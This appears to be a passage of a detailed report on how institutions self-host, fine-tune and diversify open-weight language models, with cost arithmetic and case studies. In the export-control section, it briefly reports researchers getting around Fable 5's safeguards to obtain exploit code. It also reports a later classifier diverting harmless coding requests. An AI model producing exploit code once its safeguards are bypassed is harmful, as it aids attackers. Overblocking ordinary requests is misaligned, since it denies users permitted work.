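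Hosted prices are therefore hard to beat. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, puts the price of a model about as good as GPT-4 at $0.40 per million tokens, down from $20 three years earlier. Closed models cost about six times as much per call at similar performance, according to a Linux Foundation analysis that Carey cites. If the same ratio holds per token, a comparable closed model costs about $2.40. The table shows how much of its capacity the $20 server would have to use to match several prices.

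| Hosted price per million tokens | Use needed to match it |
|---|---|
| $10, the expensive model in the routing example | 11% |
| $2.40, a closed model about as good as GPT-4 | 46% |
| $1.27, one host's price for Llama 3.3 70B | 87% |
| $0.40, a cheap model about as good as GPT-4 | Impossible (278%) |

The comparison makes self-hosting look a little worse than it is at the lower prices, because a small model could produce far more than 5,000 tokens a second on eight GPUs, or run on a cheaper machine. It also doesn't account for the difference between input and output prices. An institution should measure its chosen model's speed on its own mix of requests before relying on such a table.

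The formula also leaves out many costs. If the institution buys the server, the hourly cost has to include the purchase price spread over the machine's useful life, plus electricity, cooling and repairs. Whether it buys or rents, it also pays for storage, backup machines, security, testing, user support and staff. An employee who costs $100,000 a year adds $11.42 to the cost of every hour of the year. That raises the cost per million tokens from $1.11 to $1.75 at full use, and from $11.11 to $17.46 at 10% use.

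In the earlier example, a host charged the hospital $30 a month to summarise 20,000 letters. A small machine with one GPU might cost $1 an hour, or $730 a month. If an employee spends a fifth of their time running it, that adds about $1,670 a month. Self-hosting would then cost about $2,400 a month instead of $30, so it makes sense only if keeping the letters in the building, or keeping the same model for years, is worth the extra cost.

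Stripe has far more work than the hospital to keep its machines busy. It handles 50 million model calls a day, or as many in 35 seconds as the hospital's letters require in a month. According to Carey, Stripe cut its inference costs by 73% after moving to open models that run on vLLM, and now needs a third as many GPUs. The 73% is probably a poor guide to what an institution would save by leaving a closed service, because Stripe evidently had its own GPUs already, and using two-thirds fewer of them would explain most of the reduction.

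### How Dutch universities share the work

In March 2026 more than 80 people from Dutch universities, national infrastructure organisations and European hosting projects met in Delft to compare their experience of running models. Ahmed, Deb and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting*, published the results in November. They describe three operating models:

- **Local hosting** gives the institution the most control over data, access and how long a model stays available. It also has the highest initial cost and needs the most staff.
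- **A gateway to commercial models** is quick to set up and offers many models, but leaves the institution with privacy reviews, changing prices and dependence on suppliers.
- **A hybrid** combines local, shared and commercial services. Someone has to classify each use and decide which service may handle it.

The workshop covered four services in some detail.

| Service | Run by | Machines | Access |
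|---|---|---|---|
| Nebula | Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam | Two GPUs | Web chat and other programs |
| TULIP | Delft University of Technology | One server with three Nvidia L40S GPUs | Mainly other programs |
| AI Hub (pilot) | SURF, the shared IT organisation of Dutch education and research | A computing cluster | Mainly other programs |
| Blablador | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, for Germany's Helmholtz research centres | Gaming GPUs at first, later supercomputers and cloud machines | Separate logins for academic and industry users |

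Nebula, a small installation, runs several open-weight models and has handled up to about 35 concurrent users. A gateway program called LiteLLM gives users one address and one access key for both the local models and outside ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Because Nebula is meant to keep sensitive research data away from commercial providers, users still have to know which models are local.

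Thirty-five users send few requests at the same time, because people spend most of their time reading and typing. If each person sends a request every two minutes and the answer takes ten seconds, only about three requests are in progress at once. An agent that sends requests one after another would keep the model as busy as twelve of these people, and its long context would take up far more memory. Once agents became common, Blablador had to limit how many requests users could send, and SURF reported a similar experience. On both services, agents and benchmark tests often use far more capacity than ordinary users do.

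TULIP's three 48 GB GPUs have 144 GB of memory in total. They could hold gpt-oss-120b at four bits, with room for caches, but they couldn't hold Ergo. SURF's cluster can put idle models to sleep and accepts batch jobs, which are large sets of requests that can wait. Batch jobs help keep machines busy, and the hospital could use them too. If its doctors can wait until the next morning for summaries, one GPU can process the day's letters overnight.

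Sharing can also raise utilisation. Suppose ten universities each have the $20 server and use 5% of its capacity, so each pays $22.22 per million tokens. If they shared one server, they would use half its capacity and pay $2.22 per million tokens. The saving would be smaller if students at all ten used the server heavily in the same exam weeks, because the universities would then need more machines.

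Some universities may already have enough demand to keep a server busy. One institution at the workshop counted about 3.5 million calls a month from its network to commercial AI providers. If each call used 3,500 tokens, the average for requests from people on OpenRouter, the monthly total would be 12 billion tokens, or 93% of what the $20 server could produce. In practice, much of this traffic would arrive during the day, and some users would keep using the strongest closed models.

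The machines need constant attention. Some operators reported failures of L40S GPUs, the type TULIP uses. Blablador's staff found consumer GPUs surprisingly stable, while Nvidia's expensive Grace Hopper chips failed frequently. Limited cooling can prevent a data centre from installing some GPUs. Academic centres may also shut machines down for planned maintenance, which is inconvenient for a course that needs a model every week. Participants also worried that high Dutch electricity prices could make commercial services cheaper for occasional work.

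Blablador was largely one person's work at first, but it now has four staff and is hiring more. At the salary assumed above, four people would cost about $46 for every hour of the year, more than twice the server's $20. Ahmed and colleagues add that funding often comes from particular research projects, although a university's students and administrators may also want the service.

This evidence comes from people who chose to attend a workshop, and Ahmed and colleagues don't present it as statistically representative. Several of them work at Delft or Jülich, which run two of the services. The paper doesn't compare the services' total costs, uptime or answer quality. Nebula's 35 users are the most it has handled so far, but that figure doesn't show how long they waited or how many more it could serve. The workshop's findings are most useful as a list of problems a new operator should expect.

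### KIPITZ, the German government's platform

Germany's federal agencies share a much larger platform, KIPITZ, where they can use language models for chat, transcription, document search and their own applications. ITZBund, the government's IT service provider, runs it. About 50 models were available for local use by October 2025, according to Tiemann and Wachsmann.

ITZBund and each agency work out how many GPUs the agency needs. The agency pays for the hardware, ITZBund operates it, and a framework contract sets the charges for use. An agency can therefore get its own capacity without hiring a team to run it, but it pays for idle GPUs if it overestimates demand.

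heise online's *Invisible Revolution* gives a budget of €1.7 million for KIPITZ in 2026 and an estimated hardware cost of €40 million. The agencies' own purchases may explain why the two figures are so far apart. Spread over five years, €40 million comes to about €913 an hour before electricity and staff, so even a government has to find a lot of work for its machines.

A government paper from April 2024, hosted by the freedom-of-information website FragDenStaat (2024), sets out officials' plan in four stages. The first three would use Microsoft's Azure cloud, with ITZBund's own machines to follow later. Renting first lets an institution measure demand before it decides how many GPUs to buy.

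The German federal government told parliament in July that KIPITZ now runs in ITZBund's data centres, is allowed to process documents with the lowest German secrecy classification, and sends no data to outside AI providers (Bundesregierung, 2026). A few months earlier, Tiemann and Wachsmann had found that agencies could also use public-cloud models for first trials and non-critical work. The government may have been referring only to the local models, or the arrangement may have changed.

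Future plans again involve an outside company. The German cloud provider STACKIT will supply the infrastructure for a new federal AI platform worth about €250 million, according to its announcement *A milestone for digital sovereignty*, which lists KIPITZ among the applications.

### Why teams give up on open models

In Mozilla's survey, 51% of developers used open models in production and 63% used closed ones, according to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%, but trail closed models*.

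Mozilla also compared developers who had stopped using open models with those who still used them. The two groups mentioned cost and compliance about equally often, but those who had stopped were more likely to mention operational problems, which Carey lists as integration, maintenance and operational complexity.

A separate question asked what developers find difficult about open models:

| Difficulty | Share of developers |
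|---|---|
| Infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance | 17% |
| No major difficulty | 12% |

Cost is the most common complaint in this table, but it doesn't distinguish the people who leave from those who stay. Perhaps developers can estimate the price of a GPU in advance but discover only later how much work the software needs. Several examples of this work came up at the Dutch workshop. Different models can require different versions of vLLM, so operators have to keep several installed. Blablador's team is replacing the program it started with because that program's developers no longer actively support it. One document-search tool extracted only the headings from files, so a model using it would have answered without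 the body text.

SlashData doubts that more money would solve these problems, because large enterprises get open models into production only slightly more often than small businesses (57% versus 53%). But large enterprises may attempt harder projects.

The survey doesn't report on self-hosting separately. Its users of open models presumably include people who rent them from a host and so have much less to maintain. Carey reports that projects completed with an outside partner reach production far more often than projects a company builds alone, so an institution without an experienced team might start by paying for help.

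### What should the institution log?

A service's operator needs records to trace errors. If a doctor reports an invented drug dose, the hospital has to know which letter, model and settings produced it. But a complete log of prompts and answers would be a second collection of patient data, with its own access rules and deletion dates. It would also be valuable to anyone who broke into the server.

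Nebula's gateway counts tokens, active users and each model's usage, but by design it doesn't record conversations. These counts are enough to plan capacity and detect an overloaded model, but not to judge whether a model's answers are any good. Ahmed and colleagues note that more detailed records make a service easier to improve but create more work under privacy law. The privacy problem is greatest when a log connects named people to their prompts, since a student may not want the university to know what they asked.

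Tiemann and Wachsmann report that Munich's system, MUCGPT, stores chat histories only in users' browsers. This avoids a central archive, but support staff may have to ask a user for a copy of a bad answer. The operator may still be able to see requests, because Munich's wider AI infrastructure includes Langfuse, a program that can record them. What Langfuse records depends on how the city configures it.

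Ahmed and colleagues ask whether users could donate conversations after removing sensitive parts, or whether operators could log only at certain times or places. Donated conversations would help with obvious faults, but users can't report a mistake they haven't noticed. A university also has to make sure students feel free to refuse.

The hospital's letters are easier to handle because its records system already stores each letter and the final summary. The log can hold a reference number instead of the text, along with the model version, the settings, the response time and the result of the automatic dose check. During an audit, a doctor with access to the patient's record can open the letter and compare it with the summary. The hospital should also keep the model's first draft in the record for a limited time, since comparing it with the final summary shows what the doctor had to correct.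 The reference number is still personal data, so the hospital has to control who can read the log.

### Why a mixture often works better

Few institutions have a good reason to self-host everything. Ahmed and colleagues recommend local models where control, privacy or reproducibility matter, shared services where institutions can pool their machines, and commercial services where they are clearly better or faster to set up. Participants thought that a model six months behind the best closed ones would be acceptable for many academic uses. Researchers with more demanding work could still use a closed model.

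Companies that adopt open-weight models mostly keep their closed ones too, according to Gillin. Some German authorities also use both kinds. North Rhine-Westphalia's system, NRW.Genius, can send requests to local or cloud models, but allows cloud models only for data that needs little protection. The federal finance ministry lets staff use KIPITZ, and permits public AI services only for public data and only without logging in. These rules are simple enough for staff to follow without a trained router.

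Using an outside host alongside its own servers can also reduce the number of machines an institution has to buy. Suppose its $20-an-hour server is busy most of the day, and a few peaks each month bring an extra 263 million tokens. A second server would cost $14,600 a month and run at 2% of its capacity. At $1.27 per million tokens, a host would charge about $330 for the same work. If enough of the work is suitable for an outside host, the institution could send its least sensitive requests there during peaks and keep the rest on its own machine.

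Running several services creates extra work for the institution, which has to classify its data, review more contracts and teach staff which service they may use. Germany's economics ministry requires employees to pass a two-hour online course, with a test after each of its five modules, before they can use KIPITZ. Ahmed and colleagues suggest approving common low-risk uses in advance, so privacy officers can concentrate on difficult cases. They also suggest offering a small model by default and letting users choose a larger one when they need it.

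They also suggest having software request a model by a general name, or alias, instead of a particular version, which makes it easier to change the mixture later. The hospital's letter software could request "letter-summary", and the gateway would send the request to whichever model the hospital has approved. If a GPU fails or a better model comes out, staff can change the gateway's setting without rewriting the letter software, although doctors would still have to test the new model first.

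## What can an institution change by training a model on its own data?

The hospital's "letter-summary" alias could point to a model that the hospital has trained further on its own letters. Many organisations do without this training. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed AI agents, and 14 used off-the-shelf models with no further training. By contrast, the host Fireworks says that more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Fireworks's business is hosting such models, so its customers are probably unusual, but 20 agents are also too few to show what is normal.

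The table lists the main ways to adapt a model, roughly from the shallowest change to the deepest.

| Method | What the institution needs | What it can change | With a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A page of text, perhaps with a few examples | Format, tone and what to include | Yes |
| Document retrieval | A searchable collection of documents | The facts and examples the model has to work from | Yes |
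| Supervised fine-tuning | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of requests with good answers | How reliably the model does one kind of task | From some developers; OpenAI is ending its self-serve service |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks that software can score, and a safe place to attempt them | How the model works through a task | Only where the developer sells it |
| Distillation | Real requests, and a stronger model to answer them | A small model's skill at a narrow task | As the teacher, if its terms allow |
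| Continued pretraining | A very large body of text from one field | Knowledge of that field | Only where the developer sells it |

### Instructions and retrieval

Instructions and retrieval don't change the model's weights, so staff can try them in an afternoon and undo them in minutes. The hospital might instruct the model to write five lines in plain language and copy every dose exactly.

With retrieval, software searches the institution's documents for passages related to each request and adds them to the prompt. The passages can supply facts, such as a hospital's current drug list, or examples to imitate. Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, tested retrieved examples at the Mayo Clinic. GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B wrote the concluding "impression" of chest-scan reports from the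 radiologist's findings. For each of 599 test reports, the software gave the model the three, five or ten most similar of 11,399 older reports as examples. This brought both models' wording closer to what the radiologists had written, without any training. The study's scores measure similarity of text, so an impression can score well for matching the house style and still contain a mistake.

Retrieval can also make an open model competitive with a closed one. *Retrieve, Match, Escalate* (2026) describes a system that decides whether two shop listings show the same product. For the hardest pairs, its developers replaced GPT-5.4 with a self-hosted Qwen 3.6 that had its own web-search tool and instructions written for the search results. At equal precision, Qwen cost about a seventh as much per pair but found slightly fewer of the true matches. The developers left fine-tuning as an option for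 later.

An institution can combine retrieval with training. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* tested four models that their developers had already fine-tuned for medicine. Ordinary retrieval left their average accuracy on radiology questions at 67%, but a method that searched and reasoned in several steps raised it to 75%. Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026) write in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* that it is still unclear which approach works best on its own for clinical decisions.

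### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the institution supplies example requests paired with the answers it wants. The training software calculates the probability the model assigns to each token of those answers, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. The hospital could use a few thousand letters, each paired with a summary that doctors have corrected.

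Training a model on an institution's own data works well for teaching it a format or a set of categories. In *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), fine-tuning raised a very small model's accuracy at sorting bank customers' questions from 22.2% to 60.5%. But fine-tuning could not supply knowledge of the world that the original model lacked. A hospital that wants a model to know this month's drug list should use retrieval.

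Reinforcement learning needs a way to score a model's attempts, but no example answers. The software has the model try the same task several times, scores each attempt and adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. This suits work with a checkable result, such as code that must pass tests, better than it suits letter summaries, where a program can check that the doses match the letter but not that the summary mentions what matters.

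### What LoRA adds to the weights

Both kinds of training can adjust every weight in the model, but most institutions can use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Much of a model's calculation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices of weights. Suppose one such matrix, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

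W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The institution chooses a small rank r, here 16. B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W. Training changes only these numbers. The constant α sets the strength of the change.

When an input x reaches the layer, the model calculates Wx as before. A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 16, and B expands those 16 into a correction of 4,096 numbers, which the model scales and adds to Wx. The correction can depend on only 16 combinations of the numbers in x, which is what "low-rank" means. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model.

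LoRA mainly saves memory. Training software stores extra numbers for every weight it adjusts, including the direction of the next change and averages of past ones. For a 70-billion-parameter model, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the memory requirement as 560 GB or more for full fine-tuning and 145 GB for LoRA at rank 16. The weights alone take 140 GB at 16 bits each, so LoRA needs little more memory than loading the model.

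The trained A and B matrices are saved as a small file called an adapter. One server can hold a single copy of the base model and many adapters, and apply a different adapter to each request. The hospital could have one for cardiology letters and another for discharge letters without buying a second GPU.

A small LoRA adapter can store only a limited amount of information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that, on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. These results required applying LoRA to more than the model's attention layers and using a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. An older experiment on Llama 2 7B, summarised in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), was less favourable to LoRA. Adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed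 full fine-tuning at following instructions, while larger adapters of rank 256 matched it there but still trailed in continued pretraining.

In Thinking Machines' tests, even a rank-1 adapter was enough for reinforcement learning. In one test, the model made about 320,000 attempts at mathematics problems, and each attempt supplied roughly one bit of information, whether the answer was right or wrong. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has three million numbers, far more than it needs to store 320,000 bits.

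### Indeed: a weaker model that the company controls

*Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the job site Indeed fine-tuned an open-weight model to rank candidates for employers. The company trained a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-8B on 200,000 pairs of jobs and candidates, each with a grade from 1 to 5. Most of the grades came from another language model. A candidate's score is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the tuned model gives each one. For example, probabilities of 50% for grade 5, 30% for grade 4 and 20% for grade 3 produce a score of 4.3.

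Indeed also fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 mini. With 50,000 training pairs each, it ranked candidates 10% to 32% better than Qwen, depending on the measure. Even with four times as much data, Qwen stayed 4% to 8% behind. *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026) found a similar result for writing software tests. A fine-tuned Mistral model matched GPT-4.1 as OpenAI released it, but not the fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1.

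The job site Indeed still deployed Qwen, because it cost less to run, gave the company control over response times and couldn't be withdrawn by a supplier. In a live experiment, Qwen reduced the share of poor matches shown to employers by 27.3% compared with the existing system, and increased the share of candidates that employers kept by 7.1%. The second result is more convincing because it depends on employers' decisions rather than a model's grades. But the existing system combined separate judgments with hand-set weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much better Qwen was than a well-instructed model without this training. Wang and colleagues report using eight GPUs for training but give no cost.

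The worry about withdrawal soon proved justified. On 14 October 2026, about two weeks after the workshop where Indeed presented the work, OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1 mini and its fine-tuned versions would shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May, and existing ones can't start new training after 6 January. A customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, pointed out that supervised fine-tuning was already available only for GPT-4.1 models. If Indeed had chosen the better model, it would have had about three months to find a replacement, and it probably couldn't have trained OpenAI's recommended successor itself.

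### Emory: distillation for about six dollars

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers real requests, and the institution fine-tunes a smaller "student" model on the answers. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used this method at Emory University to label any bleeding described in head scan reports as acute, subacute, chronic or a mixture of old and new. GPT-4o labelled 2,000 real reports, and the researchers used the labelled reports to train a rank-8 adapter for Google's Gemma 3 12B. They then tested several models on 100 other reports that three radiologists had labelled.

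| Model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the teacher | 0.850 |
| Gemma, trained on real reports | 0.845 |
| Gemma, without training | 0.667 |
| Gemma, trained on artificial reports | 0.645 |

An F1 score combines the share of real findings that a model catches with the share of its labels that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The student matched its teacher only when it learned from real reports. For the last row, GPT-4o wrote 2,000 artificial reports imitating real ones. This cost more than labelling real reports, and the model trained on the artificial reports was no better than the untrained one.

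The test was limited because only five of the 100 reports described subacute bleeding and only six described chronic bleeding. The student model also reproduced its teacher's weakness on chronic cases (0.46 against 0.48). The study was retrospective, so it doesn't show how the model would perform in daily use.

Labelling the 2,000 reports cost $4.88 and the final training run cost $1.17. Mansuri and colleagues estimate that the local model costs $0.00016 per report, compared with $0.0024 for GPT-4o, and breaks even at about 900 reports a year. Their estimate assumes that other work keeps the $8,000 GPU busy. A hospital that bought the GPU for this task alone would have to label more than three million reports to recover its price. The labelling and training figures leave out the doctors' time, which is probably the largest expense.

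### Cursor: continued pretraining on a trillion-parameter model

Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token, on a large body of text from one field. It is the best of these methods for adding knowledge, and usually the most expensive. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, used it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor chose that model after comparing candidates on their knowledge of programming and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It then trained the model on a large dataset, mostly code, before using reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated its users' requests.

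The reinforcement learning ran inside a copy of Cursor's product, with the same tools. It sometimes taught the model unwanted habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and engineers had to add further rewards and penalties to correct them.

On CursorBench, a test that Cursor built from its engineers' own work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. That put Composer 2 between two leading closed models of the time, Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 at 63.9. The gain looks smaller on the public SWE-bench Multilingual, where Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 on that test when Cursor ran it but 73.0 when Moonshot did, so the improvement was either 8.6 points or 0.7. Part of Composer 2's gain probably came from learning to use Cursor's tools. That is valuable to Cursor, but another company shouldn't expect the same improvement on its own work.

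Cursor does not say what the training cost, but it used GPUs in three regions and vast numbers of virtual machines, far more than a hospital could run. For a narrow enough task, though, an institution can train its own model from scratch instead of starting from someone else's weights. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) did this at the University of Waterloo for a model that sorts search results by relevance. They did most of the work on a handful of GPUs and found the model competitive with those built on open weights.

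### When training adds little or does harm

A small test can make training look more useful than it is. *Augur* (2026) describes a system for rehearsing how people will react to new products and policies. The deployed model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, got 31 of 50 test items right, while a Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning, a quarter of the size, got 27. A difference of four items could easily be due to chance, and detecting a true gap of eight percentage points would take several hundred items. Before deciding that training was worthwhile, an institution should compare its trained model with the best untrained model it can find, with carefully written instructions and retrieval added to the untrained one.

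Training can also damage abilities that the institution didn't think to test. *LLM-as-Jev* reports that after training only on sorting requests by purpose, a model answered "yes" far too often to other questions, and its accuracy on a broad test fell from 81.4% to 74.9%. Something similar happened at Emory, where every report used for training described bleeding. One version of the trained model, which used a different output method from the one in the table, wrongly found bleeding in 4 of 19 reports that described none, compared with 1 of 19 for the untrained model. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards too, even when nobody intends it.

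LoRA tends to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. Since the adapter is separate from the base model, the hospital can limit the damage by using the adapter only for letters and sending all other requests to the unmodified model. It should also include ordinary cases in the training data, such as letters with no change of medication, so that the model doesn't learn to include one every time.

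### Private from whom?

Training on its own machines lets the hospital avoid sharing its letters with outside hosts or the model's developer. Distillation can still expose an institution's data to an outside company if the teacher is a closed model. Emory removed patients' details from its reports before sending them to GPT-4o. An institution that can't do this reliably could use an open-weight teacher instead.

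Keeping the training data private from the model's users is a separate problem, because the model can reproduce parts of it. A receptionist who isn't allowed to open a patient's record might get the diagnosis by asking a model trained on it.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, tested this on real medical case reports, adding an invented patient number to each. They trained models to read a case and give the diagnosis, then asked for the diagnosis from the number alone. A model could answer correctly only if it had memorised that patient.

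To measure memorisation, they split the records in half and trained a model on each half. They then compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the same sensitive token:

advantage = log(probability from the model that saw the record) − log(probability from the other model)

If the first model gives the true diagnosis a 40% probability and the second gives it 5%, the advantage is log(0.40/0.05), or about 2.1. General medical knowledge raises both probabilities, so its effect mostly cancels out, and a large advantage indicates that the first model memorised the record.

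Memorisation increased with longer training, larger adjustments to the weights and smaller datasets. Stopping training when the model no longer improved on unseen records removed much of it, but helped least with rare details, which are often the sensitive ones. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) suggests that small specialised datasets may instead reduce memorisation, although the risk remains. The paper also finds that models memorise personal details that appear only in the requests, so removing names from the summaries but not the letters wouldn't be enough.

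The standard protection, differential privacy, limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' tests, it removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Their own method penalises the model during training wherever its advantage over a comparison model grows too large. This brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model with little loss of quality, in models of up to eight billion parameters. But the final model trains on only half of the records, because the other half is used for the comparison model.

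The hospital's simplest protection is to remove identifying details from the letters before training, and to let only staff who may already read such letters use the trained model. Where access differs from person to person, retrieval is safer because the search software can check each user's permissions before it fetches a document. Deleting a document also removes it from later answers, whereas removing one patient's information from a model's weights usually requires retraining the model without that patient's letters.

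### Moving to a new base model

An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, because B and A are corrections to one particular W. To switch to a better model, the institution has to train a new adapter, and the same data may not work as well. In *Augur*, training Llama 3 8B on one dataset fixed 23 answers and broke one. Training the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on the same data fixed one and broke 21, mostly because the model stopped producing output that the software could read.

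The institution should therefore keep its training data, its training settings and a private set of test cases, which are worth more in the long run than the adapter. Repeating the training with these can be cheap. A run like Emory's costs a dollar or two, but checking the new model takes doctors about 42 hours if they spend five minutes on each of 500 summaries. Before switching models, Indeed also runs each proposed model alongside the existing system on live traffic for 48 hours. For Cursor, which trained all the weights of a trillion-parameter model, moving to a new base means repeating a far more expensive process, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 only about four months after Cursor's report.

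With open weights, the institution can at least choose when to switch to a new base model. Before training a replacement adapter, staff can test the new model on the existing test letters, using only instructions. If it beats the old adapted model, the hospital may no longer need an adapter.

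## Do open weights reduce dependence on a few providers?

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in a single evening because of a US government decision. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

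| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government's letter reaches Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 14 June | More than a hundred technology and security executives ask the government to lift the ban |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
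| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to users worldwide |

The letter required a licence to export the models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. It did not order a complete shutdown, but Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the licence requirement the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

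The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight K2 family. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order removed a hosted model while anyone could still download one that could write the same code.

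### What customers could have kept

Most of Anthropic's customers still had a good model. Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that Opus 4.8 and the company's other models kept working. Security teams with access to Mythos 5 lost more. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), former White House official Camille Stewart Gloster says the order gave them less time to strengthen their systems before attackers could make full use of such models.

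The table shows what several kinds of backup would have given a customer who relied on Fable 5.

| Backup | What the customer would have kept | What could still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An older Claude model | Opus 4.8, under the same contract | Anthropic or the government could have withdrawn it too |
| Fable 5 at a second host | Nothing, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft lost the model as well | – |
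| A second closed provider | GPT-5.5 from OpenAI | The US government could have restricted it too |
| An open-weight model at two hosts | That model, even if one host dropped it | Both hosts could have been subject to the same government |
| Downloaded weights on the customer's own machines | That model | The machines could have failed, or the customer's own government could have banned the model |

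None of these backups would have kept Fable 5 itself, and even the best open-weight model that month was less capable.

A second closed provider protects better against one company's bankruptcy or price rise than against US government restrictions. OpenAI kept its existing models running, but the government also asked it to limit the new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

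Any backup also takes preparation. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their software for model names, aliases, routing rules and fallbacks that might still point to Fable 5. Before switching, they also had to consider whether their contracts, data rules or sector's regulations required a review of the replacement. A hospital that sends every request through its "letter-summary" alias could change models in a minute. If each department had connected its own software to Fable 5, the hospital would first have to find all the connections.

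When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also diverted more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8 than before. A programming team that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June therefore had to test it again. If the team runs an open-weight model on its own server, nobody can add a classifier to that copy without the team's consent.

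The shutdown is only moderate evidence for open weights, because a customer with an older closed model and a tested way to switch to it would have kept service. A broader order would make the case stronger. If the government had also restricted Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a hospital outside the United States could have lost access to every leading American closed model at once, but an open-weight model on its own servers would have kept working.

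### Who will publish the next model?

Open weights let an institution move from one developer to another, but most of the popular developers are in one country, China. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla.

The supply of American open-weight models improved in the autumn. Institutions can now download Meta's Muse Spark Open, in addition to Ergo and Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter Beam. Patience (2026) reports in *Edition 15* that Meta released the 816-billion-parameter model in October and called it the most capable US open-weight model so far. An institution that can't use Chinese models now has several large alternatives, although the strongest open models are still Chinese.

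Developers can also stop publishing their best weights. Alibaba has changed course twice in 2026. It kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, then published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max only as a hosted service (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The only Qwen4 weights it has promised to publish are those of the smaller models.

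An institution that downloaded Qwen3.8-Max can keep using it, but doesn't get the improvements in the newer model. Both models have 2.4 trillion parameters. According to the Korean forum post *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), the newer one uses 71 billion of them for each token instead of 95 billion, and needs 24% to 35% fewer tokens per task on Alibaba's own test of office work. These figures suggest that the older model does about twice as much arithmetic for the same task. The cost per task on that test fell from $4.43 to $1.67 through Alibaba's service, but an institution running the old weights on its own GPUs doesn't get that saving.

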